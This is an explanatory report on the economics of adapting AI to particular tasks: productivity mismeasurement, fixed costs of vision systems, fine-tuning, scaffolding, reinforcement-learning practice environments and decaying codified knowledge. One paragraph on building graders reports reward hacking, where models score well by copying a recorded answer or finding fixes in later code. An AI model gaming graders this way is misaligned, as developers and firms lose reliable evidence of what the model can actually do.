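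Later estimates still rely on market values. In *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital*, Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2019) estimate that intangible capital related to information technology made up about 25 per cent of firms' assets by 2016, and that a small group of firms owned a disproportionate share. Wladawsky-Berger (2021), summarising Tambe and Hitt's work, writes that the estimated value of this capital rose sharply in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and fell in the bust. Some firms failed, but the survivors' staff can't have forgotten their training that quickly, so at least part of the swing must have come from investors' moods.

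### Why productivity seems to fall first

Uncounted investment also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm's 100 employees fill 100 orders a day. If the firm takes ten of them off orders for a year to redesign its procedures around new software, output drops to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although the ten employees are producing something valuable. When they return, the firm fills 120 orders a day with the same staff. Productivity now seems to have jumped, because the statistics leave out the new procedures that contribute to the output.

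Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the measurement error, which dips before it rises. For one type of equipment, their formula for the error amounts to

true growth − measured growth = m × s × (g_I − g_K)

where *m* is the uncounted investment that accompanies each dollar of equipment, *s* is spending on the equipment as a share of output, g_I is the growth rate of that spending and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock. If *m* is 3, *s* is 1 per cent, spending grows by 30 per cent a year and the stock by 10 per cent, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points a year. Once spending grows more slowly than the stock, they overstate it.

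Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer *m* from share prices and calculate that true American productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. Most of the effect came from software, and the part due to AI was still small. Cummins's objections apply to these results too, because a lower *m* shrinks the whole curve. The timing is less open to dispute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that electric motors were on sale long before factories changed their layouts to suit them, which took about a generation.

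### The chip and its surroundings

An AI chip is more like an airliner than a profiler, because it does the same arithmetic for accounts as for insurance claims. A buyer in either business should therefore pay about the same for it. Its price could still collapse if many owners sold at once, but not because it suited only one task. The set-up that an insurer needs for claims is much more specialized, like the profiler.

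Suppose an insurer has spent $1 million on chips and $3 million on setting them up for claims. If it moves the chips from claims to accounts, only the $1 million spent on the chips themselves keeps its value. That is 25 cents on the dollar, about what the aerospace plant's machines sold for.

But the insurer can keep its claims system when it moves the chips to another task. If somebody keeps the software up to date, the insurer can switch the chips back to claims the next morning. A factory loses its ability to cut wings if it sends a profiler away for the night. Once the insurer has paid to set up both tasks, it can move computing power between them almost for free, as DeepSeek did between serving users and research.

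For AI, then, the main expense is starting a task for the first time, and its size depends on how much of an earlier set-up the firm can reuse. If a set-up for accounts would also cost $3 million from scratch, and the firm can reuse two-thirds of the claims work, the move costs $1 million. If it can reuse nothing, the move costs the full $3 million, even if the chips are easy to transfer.

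## Training vision systems for single tasks

Some of the most detailed figures on starting AI on a new task come from computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image. In the early 2020s, a firm that wanted such software usually took a model already trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on pictures from the firm's own work. A model fine-tuned to spot mouldy flour could not inspect tyres, so the next task needed new pictures and another round of fine-tuning.

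### Checking ingredients at a bakery

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Bakers spend about 6 per cent of their work checking that ingredients haven't spoiled, which costs the bakery $14,400 a year in wages (5 × $48,000 × 0.06). A camera and a vision system could in principle do the checking. The costs below are based on the paper's estimates for vision tasks in general.

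| | To build | Each year in use |
|---|---|---|
| Six engineers from a supplier, for six months | $1,440,000 | – |
| Four engineers of the firm's own, part of the time | $320,000 | $240,000 |
| An expert on the task | $5,000 | $2,840 |
| Images labelled with the right answer | up to about $21 per image | the same again for retraining |
| Computing power for training | about $1.20 per million images | the same again for retraining |
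| Computing power for daily use | – | $240 at most |

The computing figures follow from the paper's formulas and its price of 34 cents an hour for a rented chip. Engineering comes to about $2.9 million over a system's expected five-year life, with later costs discounted at 5 per cent a year. Upkeep takes the equivalent of 1.2 full-time engineers. The system would replace three-tenths of a baker's work, saving the bakery about $65,000 in wages over the five years, or $95,000 counting benefits and other employment costs.

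Computing power is a tiny part of the cost. The $240 is a deliberate overestimate, because it assumes that a chip needs as many hours for the work as the bakers did. The training figure could be too low by a factor of a hundred and computing power would still be a small part of the total. If the bakery had to pay only for computing power, as in GATE, it would spend $240 a year to replace $14,400 of wages, and should do so at once. With engineering included, it would need about 150 bakers to break even, and more after paying for the images.

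The engineering cost, the largest figure in the table, has the weakest support. Svanberg and colleagues took it from a single IBM demand-forecasting project that didn't involve images, and they assumed it would be the same for every vision task. The supplier's engineers cost $40,000 a month each, and a firm might well find cheaper ones. Svanberg and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of a bare-bones version with two engineers, free images and free computing power. That system costs $165,000 to build, but upkeep still costs $122,840 a year, about six times what the bakery could save.

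Davidson counts a task as one that AI can "readily" do if the change would take no more than a year and be profitable. Six months of building would meet the time limit, but the change would not be profitable for the bakery.

### From required accuracy to a decision

Svanberg and colleagues repeated this comparison for 414 vision tasks across American businesses outside farming. They first estimated the accuracy each task requires by asking people who knew the job how often a worker could make mistakes and still count as qualified. They got about nine answers per task, and the average required accuracy was 92 per cent.

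They then estimated what a system of that accuracy would cost. In the formula they used, the error rate falls only slowly as the number of training images, D, grows:

error rate = k × D^(−0.12)

where k depends on the task. Halving the error rate takes 2^(1/0.12), or about 320, times as many images. Suppose that 1,000 images are enough for 92 per cent accuracy and that each costs a dollar. Reaching 96 per cent then takes about 320,000 images and $320,000, while the computing power to train on them still costs less than a dollar. The formula is least reliable where accuracy is most expensive. About 40 per cent of the tasks need more than 95 per cent accuracy, and the data behind the formula includes no system that accurate.

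In the last step, a firm automates a task if the system costs less over five years than the people who do the task now. Svanberg and colleagues used official statistics on the number of firms of each size and their employees' pay to estimate the result for the whole economy. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 per cent of all pay, and firms would have found it worthwhile to automate tasks making up 23 per cent of that, or about 0.4 per cent of all pay.

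These results are based on wages from 2022 and computing prices from 2023. They held up fairly well when Svanberg and colleagues changed one cost at a time. Cutting engineering costs to a fifth, or halving the cost of data, raised the share to 33 per cent at most. If a system was worth twice as much as the worker it replaced, the share was 30 per cent. Even the bare-bones version raised it only to 49 per cent, because so much vision work consists of small amounts of many different tasks spread across many firms.

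A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9 per cent of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. This fits the pattern of adoption at the time, when fewer than 6 per cent of firms used AI but those firms had 18 per cent of employees, according to survey results that Svanberg and colleagues cite.

### Buying only part of the accuracy

Svanberg and colleagues considered only systems good enough to replace a person on the task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) also consider firms that buy a less accurate system and keep people for the cases it can't handle. Several researchers worked on both studies.

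To find out what accuracy requires, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image model called a Swin Transformer. They first trained it on 500 kinds of object from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and kept another 500 kinds for the fine-tuning tests. The tests covered 80 settings, which varied in how many kinds of object the model had to choose between (2, 10, 100 or 500), how many training images it had of each (13 to 1,300), and which of four sizes it came in. The sizes ranged from about 7,000 to 88 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers made 50 observations of each setting, or 4,000 in all. The curve they fitted to most of these observations explained 96 per cent of the variation in the rest.

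They then had to convert accuracy into labour saved, and for this they used entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If all the possible answers are equally likely, entropy grows with the logarithm of their number. Choosing between two answers takes one yes-or-no question and choosing between eight takes three. A related measure, cross-entropy loss, gives the uncertainty that remains after a person or a model has looked at the image, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. The share of human looking time that AI saves is

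r = (H_task − H_AI) ÷ (H_task − H_required), up to a maximum of 1

where H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what the AI system leaves, and H_required is what a typical worker's mistakes would leave anyway.

Suppose a worker sorts machine parts into eight equally common types, so H_task is three questions. If a typical worker leaves 0.2 of a question unsettled and the AI system leaves 0.9, the system saves (3 − 0.9) ÷ (3 − 0.2) = 75 per cent of the looking. If looking takes 60 per cent of the worker's time on the task and handling the parts takes the rest, the firm saves 45 per cent of the labour.

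The fitted curve shows how quickly the returns diminish. Li and colleagues compared a small fine-tuning project with one that used four times as many images, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times as large. Training the larger model takes about 100 times as much computation.

| Possible answers | Looking saved, smaller project | Looking saved, larger project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 91% |
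| 500 | 35% | 75% |

A firm that spends $1 million a year on visual work would save another $107,000 by choosing the larger project for the two-answer task, and another $400,000 for the 500-answer task. If the larger project costs an extra $200,000 a year, it is worth the money only for the 500-answer task. For the two-answer task, the cheapest choice is to stop at 80 per cent and have people do the rest. But if the firm spent $10 million a year on the two-answer task, the larger project would save another $1.07 million and would be worth the extra cost.

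The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the time people spend on a task falls in proportion to the uncertainty the AI system leaves them. This assumption comes largely from 1950s psychology experiments in which people took longer to react when they had more possibilities to choose between. Someone who has to study the whole X-ray anyway may save far less time than the formula implies, even if the AI system has narrowed the diagnosis to two possibilities. Li and colleagues cite a field experiment in which radiologists did not always become more accurate when they saw AI's predictions. Their formula also has no separate term for checking answers that the AI system classifies as settled, so partial automation may require more supervision than they allow for.

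### What the 2026 estimate found

Li and colleagues applied this to 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations. In late 2023 they surveyed 3,778 people who knew these occupations, asking, among other things, how often workers make mistakes. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimate how many separate judgements each task involves, how many possible answers each judgement has and how much of the task is visual. Five researchers checked the estimates. Inspecting a light truck, for instance, involves about 20 judgements with two possible answers each, while identifying an animal may be a single judgement with 500 possible answers.

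When each firm has to pay for its own system, 10.8 per cent of the pay for visual work is worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for the other 2.4. More than 99.99 per cent of firms automate nothing, so the savings come from a very small number of very large employers.

Much more work is worth automating when firms can share a system. With one system per task for each industry group, such as all the firms in one branch of retail, work that earns 96.7 per cent of the pay is worth automating. With one system per task for the whole country, the share is 99.6 per cent, and partial automation accounts for only about 4 per cent of the pay. In Li and colleagues' figures, partial automation is mainly the choice of firms too small to pay for more accuracy, although the paper describes it as often the best long-run choice rather than a stage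 on the way to full automation.

Difficult tasks are an exception at the industry level. Airport security screeners spend about 24 per cent of their time on visual tasks with few possible answers, and AI could take over almost all of that work. Zoologists spend 13 per cent of their time on tasks with more than 250 possible answers. AI would save less than half of that time, and only by automating the tasks in part.

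The two studies measure different things, so their figures of 23 per cent in 2024 and 11 per cent in 2026 don't show that the share of vision work worth automating fell. Suppose that a firm pays $1 million for a task over five years, that 60 per cent of the task is visual, and that a vision system costs $700,000. Svanberg and colleagues count the full $1 million as a possible saving, so the firm automates and they add $1 million to their total. Li and colleagues count only the $600,000 for the visual part, which is less than the system costs, so the firm doesn't automate and they add nothing.

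If the system costs $400,000 and saves 80 per cent of the visual work, the firm automates. Li and colleagues then count $480,000 of the $600,000 as automated, while Svanberg and colleagues would ask only whether a system that did the whole task was cheap enough. The studies also used different wages and different curves for the cost of accuracy. Researchers in one study asked for the worst error rate an employer would tolerate, and those in the other asked for a typical error rate. Both studies took the cost of engineers from the same IBM project, so they are not independent evidence that fixed costs are high.

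### How production scale decides

In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) build the fixed cost into a model of the whole economy. For every task, they separate the one-time cost of training or fine-tuning AI from the cost of running it. Whether AI is cheaper than people then depends on how much of that work a firm needs done, as in the earlier break-even example.

They adjusted the model to match how many American firms actually used computer vision in 2023, rather than starting from one project's engineering budget, and added recent estimates of how quickly computing power is getting cheaper. They project that 23 per cent of firms, with 60 per cent of all employees, will use computer vision by 2035. The average adopter would then be about five times as large as the average firm without the technology. Svanberg and colleagues' share of pay was also 23 per cent, but this is a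 coincidence.

Differences in scale account for about 63 per cent of the variation between tasks in how well AI competes with workers. In a draft from March 2026, two months older, the share was roughly three-quarters. The exact share evidently depends on modelling choices, but in both versions scale explains more of the variation than all other factors combined. The March draft also projects that computer vision will raise output by about 7 per cent by 2075, with wages rising throughout.

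In the model, labour's share of income first falls and then recovers. Early on, firms readily replace workers as AI gets cheaper, so they spend a growing share of their money on AI. Later, the remaining work is harder to hand over, so cheaper AI mostly reduces what firms pay for the AI they use, and labour's share rises again.

The projection of rapid adoption relies on computing power getting cheaper, which is a questionable guide if engineers and images make up most of the fixed cost, as they do for the bakery. Svanberg and colleagues made a similar point about their own forecasts, which varied widely depending on how fast costs fell. They expected that the component whose cost fell slowest would eventually determine how fast the total cost fell. If the cost of a whole system halved every year, half of the exposed pay would not be worth automating until 2026. If it fell by 10 per cent a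 year, that point would come after 2042.

Matching the model to actual adoption avoids the problem of pricing engineers, but firms may have gone without computer vision in 2023 because they distrusted it or had never considered it. A model that explains adoption through fixed costs could treat these reasons as a large cost, and would then wrongly predict how firms respond to cheaper computing power.

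### One system for many bakeries

A small firm can avoid most of the fixed cost by renting a system that somebody else has built. About 30 bakeries like the one in the example would together save enough to cover the engineering. If 1,000 of them shared a system, each would pay about $2,900 over five years, against savings of $95,000. Svanberg and colleagues found that if one system could do each task for the whole country, tasks accounting for 88 per cent of the exposed pay would be worth automating. Most of the gain from sharing was already available within industry groups. As existing examples, they mention a tool for grading diamonds and a shared platform for self-driving cars.

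These estimates are best treated as upper limits, since in both studies only computing costs grow as more firms join. A supplier can spread the cost of the model over a thousand customers, but each bakery would still have to install a camera, connect the system to its own procedures and test it on its own ingredients. If that cost more than $95,000 over five years, the bakery would be better off leaving the job to its bakers, even if the service itself were free.

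The supplier also has to find customers. Svanberg and colleagues cite a sales writer's estimate that as few as 20 per cent of attempts to sell software to large firms succeed, and they doubt that any supplier could win more than a fraction of its market. Customers may refuse to share the images the supplier needs for training. One system may not suit every customer. Software that finds broken bones in X-rays may be useless for finding cancer in ultrasound scans, though official job descriptions can put both in the same task.

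They simulated this by letting the market for each shared system grow every year. Substantial automation came within a decade when the market grew by 20 per cent a year, but took decades when it grew by 5 per cent. The growth rates were assumptions rather than forecasts, but the simulation shows why the jump from 11 to 97 per cent in Li and colleagues' figures need not happen quickly.

Renting computing power helps less. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes work by Rebekah Dix and co-authors on how cloud computing turns the fixed cost of buying machines into a charge for each use. Svanberg and colleagues had already assumed that firms would rent their chips, so their $2.9 million figure covers only the cost of people's time.

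Their method may also overstate the cost for a firm that automates several tasks. It counts the full engineering cost for each task, as if the team had learned nothing from the last system and could reuse none of its software. They acknowledge that one system might serve two occupations, for instance when a doctor and a nurse read the same X-ray. Neither study measures how much less the second task costs, though that figure matters most for moving AI between tasks.

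### When no training is needed

A more fundamental objection is that a general model might check ingredients without any fine-tuning. The bakery would then send photographs to a rented model and pay per image, and most of the entries in the table's first column would no longer apply. Svanberg and colleagues accepted that this would make automation much more attractive, but doubted that general models would displace specialised ones. They expected progress to slow as training became more expensive, but so far it has not slowed.

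Their other reason has held up better. They describe a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. The developer of a general model is unlikely to have seen enough of that firm's parts to know their names. Somebody at the firm has to supply this information, as training images or a catalogue for the model to use, and the cost of doing so is specific to the firm.

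The objection applies more strongly to Li and colleagues' case for partial automation. They left very large models out of their examples because these would easily achieve full automation on tasks of ordinary difficulty. Leaving them out is reasonable for a firm that pays for its own training, but less so for one that can rent a much larger model whose developer has already paid for the training. Such a firm starts with the general model's accuracy and decides whether improving on it is worth the cost.

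Surveys of firms suggest that cost has become less of an obstacle since firms became able to rent ready-made AI. American manufacturers named cost, a lack of clear uses and a lack of skills among the main barriers to using AI in 2021, according to a study by McElheran and colleagues summarised in the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). In an August 2026 survey of businesses in the New York region, firms without AI gave cost less often than any other reason for not using it. More than a third of them worried about privacy or security, and about as many about accuracy, according to Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

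AI adoption in the region has also been much faster than projected for computer vision. According to a New York Fed passage that Human Progress reposted, more than 60 per cent of service firms and about half of manufacturers used AI in 2026, up from 40 and 26 per cent a year earlier, mostly with modest investments.

These surveys are a weak test of the fixed-cost explanation, because they cover different firms and "using AI" can mean that a few employees ask a chatbot for help. At the firms in the New York survey, a small share of workers accounted for most of the AI use. About a third of the firms without AI said they lacked staff with the skills to use it. For the bakery, this is the same obstacle as needing the engineers listed in the table.

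### From images to language

Both research teams expect their reasoning to apply to language models, but they give reasons to expect different numbers. Svanberg and colleagues think language skills transfer between settings much better than visual skills do, perhaps because developers have had more text than images to train on. Firms also tend to have plenty of text already, such as emails and conversations with customers, while many visual tasks happen where there is no camera. A language model that can write a polite refusal for one insurer can write one for another, though it still needs information about each insurer's policies.

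Li and colleagues argue that any AI with diminishing returns to training will follow the same logic. That seems right for the cost side of their model. The labour side is harder to transfer, because it treats every task as a choice from a list of possible answers. A claims handler makes such a choice when deciding whether to pay, but not when writing the letter that explains the decision, and someone has to read that letter to tell how much of it is right. The model also leaves out any benefit from work that is better than a person's and any new tasks that AI creates. Li and colleagues say that their fitted curve holds only for the range of models and tasks they tested.

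The engineering cost is probably the figure that transfers least to language models. It covers a team to build, train and maintain a separate system for one task, while a firm that rents a language model starts with a system that can already attempt many tasks. Svanberg and colleagues expected that specialised knowledge, such as the details of a firm's products, would still require fine-tuning in many cases. They left it to later work to measure how many language tasks need no fine-tuning.

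## Adapting general models to particular jobs

A firm that rents a general model still has to get it to do the job the firm's way. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) says a model needs to know both how people do a task in general and how a particular company does it under its own systems, policies and standards. Brendan Foody has a commercial interest here, since he runs Mercor, which hires experts to train and test AI, but his distinction helps to show who pays. A developer can pay for the general knowledge, but only the company knows its own rules, such as an insurer's limit of $2,000 on what it pays for a carpet.

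### Instructions, scaffolding and fine-tuning

The cheapest method is to write instructions and include them with every task given to the model. An experienced claims handler at an insurer might write twenty pages of rules and attach a dozen old cases with the right decisions. If that takes two weeks at $50 an hour, it costs the insurer $4,000. At $15 per million tokens, 10,000 tokens of instructions add 15 cents to the cost of processing each claim. Most of the text remains useful when the insurer changes models, except for passages that correct one model's recurring errors, such as a reminder to check its addition.

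Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and checks. For insurance claims, it might fetch the customer's policy and block any payment above a limit. The main expense is engineers' time, which the insurer pays for directly or through a software supplier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners, and concludes that many failures that seem to be the model's start elsewhere in the system. In one set of 1,750 attempts at programming tasks, a model submitted work every time, but an external check accepted only 44 per cent. A better model would presumably raise that figure, but the firm would still need the check to confirm the improvement.

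New models make some scaffolding obsolete. If a model can read only 50 pages at once, engineers have to write software that splits longer files and combines the results. Once a model can read 1,000 pages, that software is useless, and may do harm by preventing the model from seeing the whole file at once. Other components, such as a payment limit, stay useful however good the model is. Jarmak makes a similar distinction, leaving out prompt writing and concentrating on matters that should outlast particular models, such as testing, access limits and recovery from failures. Even a new model that needs less scaffolding creates some work, because to find out whether a component still helps, a firm has to do something like remove it and run its tests again.

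Fine-tuning requires people to produce examples of good work. A thousand corrected claims at half an hour each would cost $25,000 at the same wage. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter, report that this method suits work where good examples are easy to produce but reliable automatic scoring is hard. Foody expects more firms to train their own versions of open models, whose weights anyone can download, at a fraction of what the leading developers spend. But the training changes only one model. When a better one comes out, the firm still has its thousand examples but must decide whether to repeat the training, since the new model may do better without it.

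### From job description to automatic score

A practice environment is a simulated workplace in which a model learns by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning. Developers of general models usually pay for these environments. The environment contains the software and files that the model can use. Each task adds a request and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the result. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often supports only one.

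A developer who wants a model to assess household insurance claims and authorise payments first needs somebody to turn that job description into a task with a definite right answer. In Sequoia's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a speaker from Mercor says that lawyers do this for legal work by writing a scenario based on a real project and outlining its data room, the documents shared by the parties to a deal. For insurance, a claims handler might write a scenario about a burst pipe, in which the customer claims $3,000 for a carpet, $1,200 for a sofa and $400 for repairing the pipe. The policy pays at most $2,000 for carpets, excludes the pipe itself and deducts the first $500, so the right payment is $2,000 + $1,200 − $500 = $2,700.

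Engineers then build a working copy of an insurer's claims software and load it with the policy, the invoices and a plumber's report. They ask the model to settle the claim and write to the customer. Afterwards, a program checks that the copied database shows a payment of $2,700 to the right person and that no other claim has changed. A second model marks the letter against a rubric, a list of criteria that might include whether the letter explains the carpet limit. The payment could count for 70 points and the letter for 30.

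The designers also have to prevent reward hacking, in which the model scores well without doing the work. If the file still contains a note of what the real insurer paid, the model can copy the figure. Programming models have found answers in later versions of the code they were supposed to fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named protection against reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said it takes many rounds of checking. Varying the practice policies also helps, because if every policy pays up to $2,000 for a carpet, the model may memorize that number instead of learning to look it up.

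The task must also be one that the model sometimes completes and sometimes fails. Suppose the model tries it 64 times and gets the payment right in three attempts. Training then makes the choices in those three attempts more likely. If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, common training methods have no successes and failures to compare, so the model learns nothing. Interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, and one suggested dropping tasks once it reached about 70 per cent. Tasks therefore become less useful for training as models improve, even if the work they represent hasn't changed. The copied software can stay useful for longer, and the developer can add harder tasks to it until the real product changes.

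### What developers spend

Barber and Denain give prices for this work, as does the research firm SemiAnalysis. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese report of a July 2026 discussion among SemiAnalysis's analysts, adds a price for the most demanding programming tasks. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates the cost of the training itself.

| Item | Approximate cost | Source |
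|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Typical task | $200–$2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Top programming task | over $10,000 | 许 |
| Compute for training on one task | $2,400 | Erdil and colleagues |

The compute figure is based on a model making 64 attempts at a task and producing 500,000 tokens in each. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480. Erdil and colleagues expect a developer to use the task in five training runs, for a total of $2,400. They argue that a developer who spends that much on compute would be foolish to use a poor task to save money. In August 2025, they predicted that tasks would cost a few thousand dollars each within about a year. The most expensive programming tasks now cost more than that, but typical prices are mostly lower.

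Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, and the calculation uses the price customers pay for tokens. Analysts at SemiAnalysis think Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps at least 85 per cent of that price as gross margin. At 85 per cent, the compute would cost the developer only $360, and cheaper tasks would make more sense. The figure based on the customer price is right only if the developer is short of chips and could have sold the same computing power to customers.

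At these prices, a claims environment with a $300,000 copy of the software and 300 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $600,000. Compute would add $720,000, bringing the total to $1.32 million, a little under half the $2.9 million cost of engineers for the bakery's vision system. But if 1,000 insurers use the resulting model, each one's share is $1,320. General models have moved this part of the set-up cost to the developer, who can spread it across many customers.

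Building the environment still takes time. If each of the 300 tasks takes an expert a day, ten experts need six weeks to finish them, not counting the time to check the graders. One founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work was hard, though finding them was not especially so.

Total spending on environments has grown quickly. In September 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them over the next year. By July 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that the leading developers' combined budgets for environment data that year were well over $10 billion. AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), an article based on a talk by Sean Cai, gives $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each developer, but Cai does not make clear what this includes.

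Suppliers' revenue is a partial check on these costs. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 per cent of that came from developers of general models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same documents, puts Mercor's annualised revenue in June at $2 billion. Two rivals, Handshake and Surge, each have revenue of about $1 billion or more, according to reports from The Information and SemiAnalysis.

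Those three suppliers together have annualised revenue of at least $4 billion. Some of that comes from grading models' answers, and developers also build environments with their own staff, so total spending of $10 billion is plausible but far from certain. Most of the money pays for people's time, since Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors. The total is still modest compared with spending on computing power. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

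### How far practice carries over

The developer's spending can replace a customer's set-up only if what a model learns in one environment helps it in others. The evidence that it does is mostly anecdotal. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that language models develop strategies resembling reasoning when they train on many kinds of task with checkable answers. A founder told them that maths tasks are easy to create but carry over less well to other abilities. A researcher wanted tasks that draw on common skills, so that training on them would carry over.

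Developers' purchases indirectly suggest that what an agent learns on one website carries over only partly to others. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users. A handful of copies would have been enough if everything carried over, and the agent would be useful only on the copied sites if nothing did. The same seems to be true of business software. Deeptune, a start-up that Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

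Those purchases don't show whether the next application will need as much practice as the last. A developer could find out by keeping some applications out of training and testing the model on them. Suppose its success rate on them rises from 30 to 60 per cent after practice in 100 other applications, but only to 62 per cent after practice in 200. The second hundred would then have taught the model little that it could use elsewhere. If the rate reached 95 per cent, most firms could skip this kind of training for their own software.

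Set-up would also become cheaper if AI could build the environments. *The Training Grounds* (2026), a guide to practice environments, cites AutoEnv, a system that uses language models to write them for about $4 each on average. That is a five-thousandth of the price of a copied website, but the two may not be comparable. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many copied websites are useless because their makers used AI to write them and didn't fix the many bugs. A bad grader can also waste compute worth far more than the developer saved on building it. AI-written environments will save a lot of human work only if AI can also tell whether the scores are right.

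### Knowledge that goes out of date

Preparation may never be finished. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, model it as a stock that people build up and that decays. Each family of tasks, such as household claims, has its own stock of codified knowledge, made up of things like scoring rubrics, audit procedures and lists of exceptions. The stock changes from one year to the next according to

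k_next = (1 − δ) × k + g(ℓ)

where *k* is this year's stock, δ is the share that goes out of date in a year, ℓ is the human work that goes into the stock, and g(ℓ) is what that work adds. Each extra hour adds less than the one before. In words, next year's stock is whatever is still valid from this year plus whatever people have added.

Suppose an insurer has 100 tested rules and cases, and a fifth of them go out of date each year. Its staff have to write 20 new ones a year to keep the total at 100. If they write 30 a year, the total grows to 110, then 118, and eventually levels off at 150, when 30 go out of date each year, as many as the staff write.

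Ansari and colleagues give three reasons why codified knowledge decays. A new model may interpret an old rubric differently, customers may send new kinds of claim, such as fires from electric bicycles, or the insurer may change its own policy. The equation also applies when AI moves to another task. A new family of tasks starts with almost no codified knowledge, so people have to build some before AI can work reliably. Meanwhile, if nobody maintains the knowledge for the old task, about half is left after three years at a decay rate of 20 per cent, so switching back also takes work.

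For the whole economy, the model gives the long-run share of labour that goes into this work:

share = γδ ÷ [γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ)]

Here γ is the percentage by which output rises when the stock grows by 1 per cent, α is capital's share in production and *r* is the rate at which people discount future benefits. With γ = 0.05, δ = 0.15, α = 0.35 and *r* = 0.04, the share is 5.7 per cent. Ansari and colleagues also drew 200,000 sets of values from ranges they consider cautious. The share averaged 5.85 per cent, and four-fifths of the results fell between 3.1 and 8.5 per cent. They conclude that demand for human upkeep will last as long as the knowledge decays, however good models become.

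The ranges for γ and δ are assumptions, and the share is much more sensitive to γ. With the other values above, raising δ from 0.08 to 0.25 increases the share only from 4.9 to 6.2 per cent, because faster decay creates more upkeep but also makes knowledge less worth writing down. Raising γ from 0.02 to 0.08 increases the share from 2.4 to 8.9 per cent. So the size of the predicted demand depends mainly on how much this knowledge contributes to output, which Ansari and colleagues have not measured.

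The prediction also assumes that only people can add to the stock. If AI tools made their work ten times as productive, the share would stay the same in the model, because the economy would keep a larger stock. If AI could do the upkeep without people, demand for human work could disappear even though knowledge kept going out of date. Ansari and colleagues refer to "our platform data" on contractors' pay, so they appear to have a commercial interest in that demand lasting.

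### Can models learn on the job?

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, is among those who argue that AI needs so much preparation because it cannot learn from experience as people do. A new claims handler makes mistakes, hears about them, and after six months knows which builders overcharge. A model whose weights stay fixed starts each claim knowing no more than it did on the first, unless someone has added the lessons to its instructions or training. On this view, developers pay to train models in one skill after another because the models can't learn them on the job.

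Mercor's plans fit that argument. 茄子 reports that its fundraising documents forecast more revenue from start-ups and large companies than from developers of general models by 2028, with the developers' share falling below a third by 2030. If that happens, firms will still be paying for much of the work of preparing models for their own use, even after developers have spent years training them more broadly. But a forecast for investors is weak evidence. The developers' current spending is weak evidence too, because a developer that expected models to learn on the job within three years could still sensibly buy environments today if better models repaid the cost within a year.

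Those who disagree with Patel expect broad training, long context and memory to make separate preparation for each job unnecessary. Context is the text a model can take into account at once. If it is long enough, the model can read the insurer's whole manual and hundreds of past decisions before each claim. Memory software saves corrections and shows them to the model later. Suppose a manager spends six minutes correcting each of 200 different mistakes. That takes 20 hours, or $1,000 at $50 an hour, and every copy of the model at the firm can then use the corrections. Without memory, the model repeats the mistakes and the firm pays for the manager's supervision again.

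OpenAI's forecast seems to support the more optimistic view. The company expected to spend $500 million on training data in 2026 and $200 million a year by the end of the decade, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. These figures are hard to reconcile with a combined budget of well over $10 billion for the leading developers, unless they cover different things. OpenAI may have counted environments under another heading, in which case the expected drop in data spending is weak evidence of what environments will cost.

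Memory also needs some engineering. Jarmak recommends keeping an unaltered record of past work alongside the condensed notes that a model reads, because a later system may need to rebuild the notes in another form. A person or an AI system also has to remove notes that no longer apply, or the model will keep using outdated rules such as last year's carpet limit.

Written notes suit facts like that limit, but they may work less well for judgement. A handler's sense that a claim is fraudulent comes from thousands of cases, and the handler may be unable to explain it. A model could perhaps find the same patterns in the old files, if they record which claims turned out to be false. Some evidence arrives late, which delays even a model that learns perfectly. If a wrongly refused customer takes three months to complain, the model may handle thousands of similar claims before it can learn from the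 complaint.

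## Sending engineers to install AI agents in companies

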